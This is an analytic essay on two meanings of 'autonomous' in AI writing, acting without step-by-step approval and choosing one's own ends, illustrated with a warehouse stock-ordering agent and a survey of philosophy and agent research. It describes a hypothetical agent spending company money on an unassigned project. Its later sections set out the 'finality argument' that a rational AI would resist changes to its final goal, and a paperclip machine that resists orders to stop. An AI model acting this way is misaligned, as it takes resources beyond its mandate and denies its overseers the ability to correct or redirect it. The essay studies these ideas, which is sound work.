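# Two meanings of "autonomous" in debates about AI: acting without approval and choosing one's own ends

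## Two meanings of "autonomous"

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "autonomous" in two senses. Engineers, regulators and manufacturers mostly apply it to machines that carry out a task without a person approving each step, such as a car that drives itself or a program that books travel. Philosophers mostly apply it to beings that decide for themselves what to pursue. Both uses are legitimate, but confusion arises when an argument switches from one to the other. Lawyers at the University of Queensland find that participants in regulatory debates misunderstand each other for this reason.

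The two properties call for different responses. A machine that runs unsupervised needs limits and someone who can stop it. If a being chooses its own ends, people also have to consider what it will come to want, and perhaps what they owe it.

### An agent that keeps a warehouse stocked

Suppose a company assigns a software agent (a program that can take actions such as sending messages or making payments) to keep a warehouse stocked. The agent reads the sales figures, estimates what will run out, compares suppliers and drafts purchase orders.

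Version A sends every draft order to a manager and waits for approval. Version B is the same software with the same task, but the company has given it a payment account, and it places the orders alone. The manager sees the totals at the end of the month. Version C stops ordering and spends its time and the company's money on a project that nobody gave it, such as a catalog of the birds that pass the loading-bay cameras. The catalog doesn't help keep the shelves full, and version C isn't making it for that purpose.

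The only difference between A and B is a permission. It gives B *operational independence*, meaning that B acts for some period, or on some task, without a person approving or directing each step. This independence comes in degrees. For example, the company could let B buy packing tape freely but still require a signature on any order above 10,000 dollars.

Unlike A and B, version C has *self-direction*, meaning that it chooses its own ends, or can revise them, instead of pursuing ends that someone else has set. An end, or final goal, is what an action is ultimately for. A means, or subgoal, is an action or aim that an agent adopts because it serves a further goal. Version B chooses suppliers and delivery dates, but these are means to an end that the company set, which is to keep the shelves full. The company is B's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf a system acts and who may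 change or withdraw its task.

A human stock clerk in B's job would also order without asking and serve the company's end all day. But the clerk can conclude that stock-keeping is not worth doing, and resign. Self-direction is a capacity, so it may not show in an ordinary week's work. An observer who saw only their orders could not tell which one had it.

Starting work unasked is not enough for self-direction either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes "proactive" assistants, which compare what they observe with standing commitments and decide, without a fresh instruction, whether to act. If B picked up a storm forecast and ordered road salt overnight, it would be proactive in this sense, but it would still be serving an end it had been given.

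### Two properties, four cases

Operational independence and self-direction vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Someone else sets the ends | The agent sets its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each step** | Version A: drafts stock orders and waits for the manager | Version D: proposes projects of its own and can start none of them without the manager's signature |
| **No person approves each step** | Version B: places stock orders alone | Version C: drops the stock and pursues its own project |

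Discussions of AI often miss Version D. It invents projects as freely as C does. It suggests the bird catalog, and when the manager refuses, it suggests something else. But it has no payment account and can only submit proposals. Many people work under similar limits. A medical researcher may think up all her own studies but be unable to begin any of them until an ethics board agrees.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy* (2003), saw "two very different conceptions" of autonomy emerging in research on software agents. Some researchers meant the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention. Others, including Luck and his co-authors, meant the ability to generate goals. They held that an agent that generates its own goals may depend on others to get anything done without being any less autonomous. They also treated independence as a matter of degree and goal generation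 as something an agent either can or cannot do, though they admitted in passing that this sets aside possible degrees of goal generation.

Version D is overlooked, likely in part because many writers rank autonomy on a single scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) ends its scale at "full autonomy", where a system performs all tasks without oversight or control. That scale measures only operational independence, so D ranks at the bottom with A, even though A proposes only stock orders. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), the top of a three-level scale is a system that develops its own objectives. D would rank high on that scale for its objectives but low for its freedom to act. The manager has to check whether A's orders are right, but with D she also has to ask what each proposal is for.

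Ferreira also asks who can withdraw the task, a question the table leaves out. Ferreira classifies an agent as autonomous when nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, wherever its goals came from. So if the company handed B its task for good and gave up the right to change it, B would become autonomous in Ferreira's sense, even though its only end would still be the one the company gave it, keeping the shelves full.

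Some authors instead separate the two meanings by the kind of being described. *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (Funk and Coeckelbergh, 2019) contrasts a descriptive use of the word for technical systems with a normative use for humans. The law-journal article *Autonomous AI* (2023) separates "Person Autonomy" from "Machine Autonomy". These labels fit most present usage, but they fit versions C and D badly because both are machines with a property that the labels suggest belongs to persons.

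### From Greek cities to software agents

The word joins the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law, and the Greeks used it mainly of cities. According to Hansen (2015), in *The Dependent Polis*, *autonomia* in the classical period implied that a city kept its own constitution free from interference, made its own laws, set its own taxes, ran its own courts and conducted its own foreign affairs. The opposite was *hypekoos*, a subject city. For a city, then, being free from outside control and making its own law went together. An outside power could even grant a city autonomy. The historian Xenophon recorded the decree of 387 BC in which the Persian king Artaxerxes declared that the Greek cities outside Asia, with a few exceptions, should be autonomous, and threatened war on anyone who refused the terms.

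When applied to a person, "autonomous" was at first a reproach, and it became praise much later. In Sophocles' tragedy, the chorus calls Antigone *autonomos* because she has put her own judgment above the laws of the city, as Kenneth Seeskin explains in the encyclopedia article *Autonomy*. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who did not use the term, defined moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* presents as a forerunner of Immanuel Kant's view. Kant then made autonomy a property of the will: a rational being owes obedience only to a law of which it can regard itself as the author. This does not let people do as they please, because for Kant the only law one can coherently give oneself also upholds the dignity of others. Self-direction requires less than Kant's autonomy, so Version C has it whether or not its project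 is sensible or decent.

Roboticists inherited the word "autonomous" from engineers, who had used it since the days of the steam engine's centrifugal governor, according to Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autonomy*, a web page that accompanies a robotics textbook by Robin Murphy. The governor has weights that swing outward as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. This holds the engine at a speed that a human chose, without human intervention. The page calls this "computational" autonomy, as opposed to the "political" autonomy of a robot that rejects its makers' authority.

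By the 1990s computer scientists were using the word both ways. In a much-cited 1996 definition, quoted by Hooker and Kim (2019) in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Franklin and Graesser wrote that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Yet the machines of the period pursued agendas that their builders had given them. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that loose usage had cost AI and robotics an important concept, the making of one's own law, which biology, philosophy and law had kept. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig writes that AI researchers usually mean that an agent can operate without human guidance, and assume that its purpose is fixed, whereas philosophers mean that it can choose its purpose. Totschnig argues that a machine could in principle do this.

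The technical sense now dominates writing on AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, gives a near-identical definition that cites the OECD. Some research still combines the two senses, though. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers varied the "self-directedness" of AI systems across scenarios and described it as freedom from outside control together with the self-generation of goals and means. Bradshaw and colleagues had earlier used the term only for freedom from outside control. If people judge a more "self-directed" system differently under the broader description, it is unclear which property caused the difference.

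### Equivocation and the substitution test

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, so that its conclusion does not follow. A textbook example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true only if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

People can confuse the two meanings of "autonomous" in either direction. One mistake is to infer that a system has aims of its own because it runs unsupervised. Someone might reason that Version B is autonomous because it places orders without asking, that autonomous beings have their own agendas, and that B therefore has an agenda the company needs to discover. The inference is tempting because it rarely fails with people, since any adult who can run a stockroom alone also has purposes beyond the stockroom. But those purposes don't come from working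 alone, and a clerk would have them even under strict supervision.

In the other form, people argue that a system needs no special supervision because it has no aims of its own and so is not really autonomous. The claim that machines are not autonomous is common. Thomas Christian Bächle, in HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), reports that the debate sometimes comes down to arguing that machines lack free will "and hence cannot be autonomous at all". Even if that is right, a system may still need supervision, because it can do harm while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. If a fault in the sales feed adds two zeros to the demand for garden hoses, Version B buys a hundred times too many while still pursuing the company's own end. Hooker and Kim imagine a caregiver robot whose owner tells it to make dinner, and which chooses to do so by putting the owner's cat in the microwave.

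Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of AI, describes how an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the engineers had left it without an automatic emergency brake because they feared erratic stops. Nothing in this account requires the car to have had ends of its own. Wheeler concludes that systems that are autonomous "in only the milder sense" of taking over control from us are arguably the more pressing worry.

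A simple check, the *substitution test*, catches both forms:

1. Find the sense of "autonomous" that the text defines, or that its examples fix if it gives no definition.
2. Work out which sense the conclusion needs.
3. Put the defined sense in place of the word throughout, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

The argument that B has an agenda uses "autonomous" in two senses. B was called autonomous because it places orders without approval, but the conclusion follows only if B is self-directed. If the word means placing orders without approval throughout, the general premise becomes "beings that place orders without approval have their own agendas", which nobody has shown. If it means self-directed throughout, that premise holds, but nobody has shown that B is autonomous. The argument therefore fails, though its conclusion may still be true. Someone who thinks that long unsupervised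 operation tends to give a system its own aims can add that claim as a premise, but would need evidence for it.

Loose wording is an error only when the argument depends on it. An advertisement for a forklift that "decides for itself" where to drive is careless, but operational independence is enough to support the claim that the forklift needs no driver. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* is a less clear case. It uses "hence" to move from autonomy as self-government to autonomy as the absence of real-time human intervention, which is a different thing. This slip does not undermine the claim in its title, because the paper goes on to define a fully autonomous AI as one that develops its own objectives *and* lacks responsible human oversight, which is version C. Anyone who quoted the title against version B would need a separate argument.

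The robotics page makes a weaker argument, although it clearly separates computational from political autonomy. It concludes that a robot "would not take over the world" unless somebody programmed it to. In the computational sense, this means that a machine able to perform tasks independently will never take control that people did not mean to give it. The distinction supports only a narrower claim, that the ability to perform tasks independently does not give a machine a wish to be its own master. The page itself acknowledges that AI programs have had unintended consequences because their bounds were "poorly stated", and such bounds can let a machine take more control than anyone intended, even without that wish.

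## Acting without step-by-step approval

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses. Someone other than the robot decides what those tasks are, so a robot can fully meet this definition without choosing its own ends.

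*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reports that the predominant definition of autonomy in human-robot interaction research is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. This definition is looser than the ISO one because it doesn't mention sensing, so it includes machines that nobody would call autonomous.

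### Prime numbers, shares and gardens

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) uses a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers to show the problem with defining autonomy as the absence of human intervention. The program runs without intervention because the programmer settled every step when writing the code. If that were enough to make it autonomous, almost any program that runs to the end without stopping for input would be autonomous too.

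In Johnson and Verdicchio's next example, a software agent connects to a server and buys shares in the best company, by criteria that its designers wrote into it. Sometimes two companies tie. One version of the agent then messages its user and buys shares in whichever company the user names. The other breaks the tie itself, perhaps by choosing the first company alphabetically, the older one, or one at random. Unlike the printer, both versions act on data that arrive while the program is running. The second version also doesn't need the user to break ties, so they rate it more autonomous.

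By their definition, an artifact is autonomous when its course of action is determined at run time (while the program runs, not when someone writes it), based on conditions in its environment and without human intervention. Operational independence must also include the run-time condition. Otherwise it would cover the printer, where a supervisor who had to approve each number would have nothing to decide.

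Agents that run on language models meet the run-time condition by design. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. Version B of the stock-keeping agent works this way. Its code doesn't specify a supplier, because the choice depends on that morning's prices.

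Johnson and Verdicchio use a garden to show what sensors add. The owner of a device that waters on a timer has to switch it off after heavy rain and turn it on for extra water in a heat wave. A device that measures soil moisture needs neither adjustment. With wheels and arms, it could check all the gardens in the area and turn on the nearest spigot at each one. They count all of this as a gain in autonomy, which they think increases both as people intervene less and as the artifact's scope of action widens.

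It is better to keep those two things apart, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does. The paper uses "autonomy" to mean only the lack of user involvement, and "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The two carry different risks for whoever is responsible for the agent. Wider scope increases the damage one mistake can do, and with less intervention, people take longer to notice it. Neither gives the robot a purpose of its own, since it still waters gardens because people want them watered.

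Machines like these are often unpredictable, and people easily mistake that for willfulness. Owners who find the watering robot gone can guess that it is in someone else's garden, but not whose. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute this unpredictability to missing information. Anyone with the market data and the trading agent's criteria could usually predict its next purchase. The exception is when the agent breaks a tie using a truly random source, such as a sensor that records which way a photon leaves a half-mirror. Nobody can predict the result, but the agent is still buying shares for its user by a rule that its designers chose.

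Designers also limit what a machine can do when they choose its sensors and actuators (the parts through which it acts on the world). The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its path but can be sure that it won't climb the walls. Johnson and Verdicchio think the same holds for machines that learn. Microsoft withdrew a Twitter bot that had picked up racial slurs from users, but the bot had learned only new things to tweet, not how to use internet banking, for example. They use this point to argue against well-known scenarios of AI catastrophe. The point was stronger in 2017 than it is now. The example agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* can browse the web, run code and operate a graphical interface, so it can do much of what a person can do at a desk, including internet banking.

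### What a machine can do and what it may do

People can also let a machine do much less by itself than it is capable of. NASA did this with its early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call this under-reliance in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

To explain it, they split autonomy into two dimensions. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to take care of itself, which in their examples means being competent at its task. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, the sense in which a political district can be an "autonomous region". The rovers were self-sufficient enough to do more than NASA's rules allowed. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation it isn't competent to handle. A company makes this mistake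 if it gives Version B a payment account before the sales data are reliable. Bradshaw and colleagues add that even when a machine's freedom matches its competence, it causes trouble if the people working with it can't tell what it is doing or why.

Their "self-directedness" describes what other people permit a system to do, though it is easy to misread as self-direction. NASA could have raised a rover's self-directedness by changing its own policy and leaving the software alone, and the rover would still have been exploring Mars for NASA. Version D, by contrast, chooses its own ends but has almost no self-directedness, because it needs a signature to start anything.

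Luck and his co-authors treated generating one's own goals as the mark of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues classify this view under self-sufficiency because Luck's group described autonomy as something a machine has in itself, not relative to its surroundings. But a machine can generate goals and be very bad at achieving them. Version C, for example, could adopt the goal of studying the birds in the loading bay and never learn to tell a gull from a pigeon. The article by Bradshaw and colleagues sets out to clear up the confusion over "autonomy", but it divides the meanings of the word differently and has no separate category for self-direction.

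Its two dimensions separate what a system can do unsupervised from what anyone permits it to do. Testing can show a system's capabilities, but finding out what it is allowed to do means checking its settings and the rules around it. In agents that run on language models, the permission is often set outside the model, in the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, which Reid and colleagues call the harness. The harness can hold an action until a person approves it, so versions A and B could run the same model and differ only in one harness setting. Armed forces can similarly restrict a weapon to less than it is technically capable of doing.

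Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users let Claude Code, the company's programming agent, act without step-by-step approval. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience alone changes users' habits.

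Anthropic also concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users let them exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence comes from the longest turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump at each one. A comparison with outside tests is weaker evidence. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, this figure isn't directly comparable with turn length, because it measures how long the task takes a person rather than how long the model runs.

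### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its five levels on the same separation. According to the paper, developers can decide how much an agent involves its user, whatever the agent is capable of. The levels are defined by the user's role, and each is illustrated with the same model, tools and request, from a user who wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

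| The user's role | What the agent settles | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | Suggested search terms, summaries on request | Plans all the work and can turn it to another question at any moment |
| **2. Collaborator** | Its share of the tasks, such as reading and summarizing reports | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
| **3. Consultant** | The plan and most of the work, after asking for the user's views | Pauses the agent and asks for changes, but can't take over |
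| **4. Approver** | The plan, the choice of datasets, a proposed format for the report | Approves or refuses when the agent gets stuck or reaches a consequential step |
| **5. Observer** | Everything, including its own research questions and ways around obstacles | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent off |

The user sets the goal at every level, and from level 1 to level 5 the agent gains only more freedom in how to pursue it. At level 5 it writes its own research questions, but they serve the report that the user asked for. If it dropped the economy as its topic and wrote about something else for its own sake, no level on the scale would describe its behavior.

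At higher levels, the user has less control over the goal after setting it. At level 1 she can narrow the question to manufacturing at any time, but at level 5 she can only stop the agent and start again. For Ferreira, autonomy depends on whether anyone keeps authority over the task. Ferreira therefore classifies a car as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives itself. By that reasoning, a level 5 agent is probably delegated too, since the user can still withdraw the task by switching it off.

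The "user" in this scheme is whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. In one of the paper's examples, someone puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes a request to a specialist medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. If the medical agent waited for the chatbot's approval before every action, it would rank low on the autonomy scale, at level 1, even if no person approved its actions and its operational independence was therefore high. A low level is a sign of human oversight only if the user is a person.

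The paper's proposed test for assigning levels also shifts the focus from permission back to competence. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved, and rate it at level 5 if it passes. If it fails, they add user involvement a little at a time until it succeeds, which shows the least help it needs. Suppose a developer makes a very capable agent ask before every action. It would reach level 5 if the evaluators switched that requirement off, and a much lower level if they left it on.

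### The thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on and off according to the temperature it measures, and nobody approves each switch, so it only just meets Johnson and Verdicchio's definition. Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with "an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness" in its limited tasks, but note that a home thermostat isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

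*Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, defines autonomy differently. It classes systems that follow prescriptive rules without deviation as automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to compose different courses of action and select among them to accomplish goals. A thermostat can't do this, and the trading agent that settles ties alphabetically probably can't either.

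Engineers have good reason to want the board's distinction, since a system that composes its own plans is much harder to test than one that follows a fixed rule. The distinction matters less to the question of who approves what. Nobody signs off on each firing of the furnace, so the thermostat has operational independence in one small function. Anyone who infers from "it acts without approval" that "it has its own agenda" must conclude the same about the thermostat. But a resident, or the maintenance staff in an office building, chose the temperature it maintains. Even if a program varies the temperature over the day, Johnson and Verdicchio note, a person has to set the program's parameters.

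### "Supervised by humans to some degree"

The Defense Science Board's earlier report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), advised commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree" and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. The board worried that the press and some military leaders pictured computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this picture was slowing the adoption of useful machines. But if every machine has a supervisor, it may seem that no machine acts independently, which would undermine this whole notion of autonomy.

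That doesn't follow, because independence is always in some function and for some period. The manager who reads Version B's totals at the end of the month supervises it to some degree, but she doesn't supervise an order that B places on the third and the supplier ships on the fourth. Distance can also limit supervision. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing distant spacecraft, which the agency designed because signals to and from Earth would take too long for controllers to deal with urgent problems. Controllers can supervise such a mission as a whole and still have no say in what the spacecraft does while a signal is on its way.

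The Defense Science Board also stresses that the software contains limits, set by its designers, on what the computer may do. These limits are a form of control, but nobody exercises that control during the run. If a limit is wrong for the situation, a supervisor can help only by noticing the problem and stepping in before it causes damage.

The board's analysis supports the narrower way of speaking. The board observes that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people can keep control of one while delegating another. A drone can follow its waypoints by itself while people on the ground handle takeoff and landing. The board therefore told the Department of Defense to abandon "levels of autonomy", which suggest that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. The advice also applies to AI agents. An agent might work at level 4 when it gathers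 articles and at level 2 when it writes to a client. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, which would not show this difference.

The Uber test car in Arizona shows why a claim that a system is autonomous should name the function it covers. The car handled ordinary driving independently, but without automatic emergency braking it relied on the safety driver in an emergency, and the driver's presence did not prevent the crash.

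By 2016 the Defense Science Board had partly moved toward this view. Its summer study acknowledges that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes uses the term "autonomous capabilities" instead of autonomous systems. A draft of ISO's robotics vocabulary similarly ties the degree of a robot's autonomy to "a particular application".

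## Choosing one's own ends

A stock clerk can turn down the job of keeping a warehouse full, take up a project nobody gave her, ask herself whether she is glad that she cares about full shelves, or decide that something she has worked for all her life isn't worth it. Writers on autonomy disagree about which of these abilities makes a being's ends its own, so they also disagree about which machines could be self-directed.

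### Refusing, originating, endorsing, revising

Refusing an assigned goal is the weakest evidence that a machine chooses its own ends, because it may be obeying another instruction. Ferreira describes assistants that act under a mandate, a revocable record of what they may do on a principal's behalf. Even a clear instruction from the principal doesn't widen the mandate unless the principal formally amends it. So if version B declined a manager's order for forty television sets because the company had limited it to garden supplies, it would only be putting one of the company's instructions ahead of another.

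Originating a goal takes more than having one that nobody assigned, because chance can produce such a goal. Suppose version C took up its bird catalog because a random number generator picked "birds" from a list of hobbies. Nobody told version C to study birds, but nothing about it explains the choice. Most of the explanation is that a programmer wrote the list and set up the random draw.

To endorse a goal, an agent needs an attitude toward its own goals as well as toward the world. Revising a final goal goes further, since an agent can examine and approve of all its goals without changing any. These abilities get roughly stronger in that order, but having one doesn't guarantee having the earlier ones. For example, a nun may endorse the rule of her order after years of reflection without having originated any of it.

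### What philosophers ask of a person

Kant's idea of autonomy requires more than any of these abilities. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the law that a will gives itself can't depend on what the will happens to want. If a desire supplies the law, Kant calls the will heteronomous, or ruled by something else. A man who tells the truth only to protect his reputation is heteronomous, even though the wish for a good reputation is his own. By this standard, liking birds would not make version C autonomous.

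Kant also held, in the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, that other people can force me to do things that serve an end but can never force me to have an end, because only I can make something my end. On this view, either version B has made full shelves its own end, which nobody else could have done for it, or full shelves are the company's end and B is a means to it. When engineers talk about "giving a system a goal", they leave unclear which of these they mean.

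Harry Frankfurt's account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is based on people's desires about their own desires, not on moral law. He observed that people want things and also want to have, or not to have, particular wants. He compared two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on a different desire, so when he takes the drug, he is acting on a desire he rejects. The other is content to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt called a being that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton", and noted that a wanton may be excellent at working out how to get what it wants. Version B could become far better at its job and still be a wanton. Version C could be one too, if it pursues the catalog without caring whether it is the sort of agent that does.

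Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the whole person. In response, Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats autonomy as a capacity rather than a particular match between desires. Autonomous people can reflect critically on their first-order wishes and accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he doesn't want the Sirens' song to change the ship's course. Odysseus is living by a preference about his own preferences, so like version D, he directs himself without being free to act on every wish.

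Someone else may have produced a person's endorsement of a desire, even if the person has the capacity to endorse or reject desires. For example, a person brought up never to question a subordinate role may reflect on it and sincerely approve. Dworkin's earlier work therefore also required that manipulation or deception not distort the reflection. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) made the history of a desire central. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to how it was forming and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that blocks self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

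Christman's test works poorly for a machine with only one goal. If version B learned how the company had installed its concern for full shelves, it could judge that history only by whether it had helped keep the shelves full. It would presumably approve, but we would learn nothing from its approval. The test works for people because they have other values, such as honesty or loyalty to a friend, that a desire's history can violate.

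### What agent theorists ask of a machine

Researchers who build software agents wanted a criterion for autonomy they could write into a specification. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts everything into three nested classes. An object is anything with features and possible actions. An object with a goal is an agent. The goal may be someone else's, so a coffee cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee. An agent that also has motivations is autonomous.

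In "A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy" (1995), Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define autonomous agents as those with motivations, from which they generate their own goals. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. A motivation differs from a goal because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. For example, greed is a motivation that may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

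Luck and d'Inverno's example of a potentially autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it generates goals of attaching tires to cars. When its power runs low, it may generate the goal of recharging instead, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals. But they define its "achievement" as attaching tires to cars, which is what the factory's owners want, and a robot that recharges and cools down attaches more tires. The robot generates each goal itself, but someone else chose the purpose they all serve. If a company gave version B a "motivation" to keep shelves full, B would qualify as autonomous under their definition without any change in what it does.

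The later chapter by Luck and colleagues allows a fixed range of motivations that "can be regarded as being innate". These motivations would then act as final goals that the robot cannot revise. The account therefore deals mainly with originating goals and much less with revising final ones.

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) separated "executive" from "motivational" autonomy and treated both as relations, in which an agent is autonomous *from* someone or something. Executive autonomy is close to operational independence, and motivational autonomy is close to self-direction. In slides for a 2011 talk, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi adds that an agent may be autonomous from another for one goal but not for another, and that the complete form of autonomy is having goals of one's own.

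The slides also explain how an agent can serve other people without losing its goal autonomy. Such an agent "adopts" the other person's goal. It comes to pursue the goal because it believes the other person has it, and it has its own motive for doing so. The motive may be selfish, like that of Adam Smith's butcher, who supplies dinner out of regard for his own interest, or altruistic. An agent that adopts an order could also have disobeyed it. Castelfranchi contrasts this with a goal written in from outside, where the agent has no real choice. The clerk has adopted the company's goal, perhaps for her wages, while the company has written the same goal into version B.

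Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, treated autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions. An agent is more autonomous to the extent that its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that guide its behavior, that those mechanisms arise from within and not from an outside design, and that it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler thinks that these dimensions show how a purely mechanical system could have a robust kind of autonomy, but that they leave out the ability to form a life plan of one's own and modify it in light of experience. Wheeler expects that explaining what makes a plan the agent's own will require an account of the self.

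Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, defined "weak" autonomy as choosing the means to externally defined goals, and "strong" autonomy as setting one's own goals and values. To become strongly autonomous, a machine needs a "self modification function" that can rebuild the part of it that evaluates actions, and so change its goals. Yamada's criterion is whether a machine's behavior lets others interact with it meaningfully, regardless of whether it has consciousness or inner thought.

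This leaves open what would guide the rebuilding. Yamada also supports the view that diverse intelligent abilities can arise from the single principle of maximizing value. If that principle governs self-modification too, the machine changes its goals whenever different ones would yield more value, but its final goal is still to maximize value. Totschnig finds the same gap in an earlier model by Witkowski and Stathis, who require an autonomous agent to set its own goals but give it a fixed preference ordering that determines which goals it chooses.

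### Why a rational agent might keep its final goal forever

Some writers on the long-term risks of AI argue that a rational machine would never revise its final goal. Totschnig calls this the "finality argument" and attributes it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. It runs as follows:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal and judges every possible action by how well it serves that goal.
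2. Changing the final goal is one of the actions open to it.
3. An agent that changed its final goal would afterward work for the new goal, which makes the old one less likely to come about.
4. So, judged by the goal the agent has now, changing it is a mistake, and there is no higher goal that could justify the change.
5. Therefore the agent will never choose to change its final goal.

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who would alter it to enjoy burning them. The agent's future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so it has reason to prevent the alteration. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

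The argument is compatible with an agent that disobeys. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into them. If its makers told it to stop and plant trees, it would resist, because planting trees makes fewer paper clips. It could therefore refuse an assigned goal and still be unable to revise its final one. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. An agent might, for example, change its goals so that other agents trust it more as a partner, if that served its present goals better.

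One objection is that people do change their final goals. A political activist may give up the cause and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and upbringing left most humans without a well-defined final goal, so different impulses prevail at different times. They see this as a design flaw that engineers needn't copy. Another objection is that a being that never reconsiders its purpose doesn't seem very intelligent. Bostrom answers that this judgment may reflect human habits of mind, and that a machine might regard what we call obstinacy as consistency. Totschnig accepts that both replies have some force, but challenges the argument's assumption that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes.

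### How learning might change a goal

Totschnig argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects its goal in two ways, one of which is by affecting what the goal means. The philosopher Steve Petersen had made this point about the paper clip machine. Once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people, it has to decide whether a bent wire that can never hold paper together is still a paper clip. Petersen thought that an exact technical description of the wire might avoid the problem. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If we found an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to decide whether to follow what its writers wrote or what they would have written had they known what we know.

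That argument shows that a fixed form of words can't guarantee fixed behavior. Totschnig goes further and says that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for practical purposes, determining the goal by itself. This doesn't follow, because an agent can interpret a goal unpredictably and still be faithful to it. If version B learned that the company now sold only downloads, it would have to work out what "keep the shelves full" could still mean. Its answer might surprise everyone, but it could still be trying to do what the company wanted. The next section looks at how far an agent can stretch a vague instruction before it is choosing the end itself.

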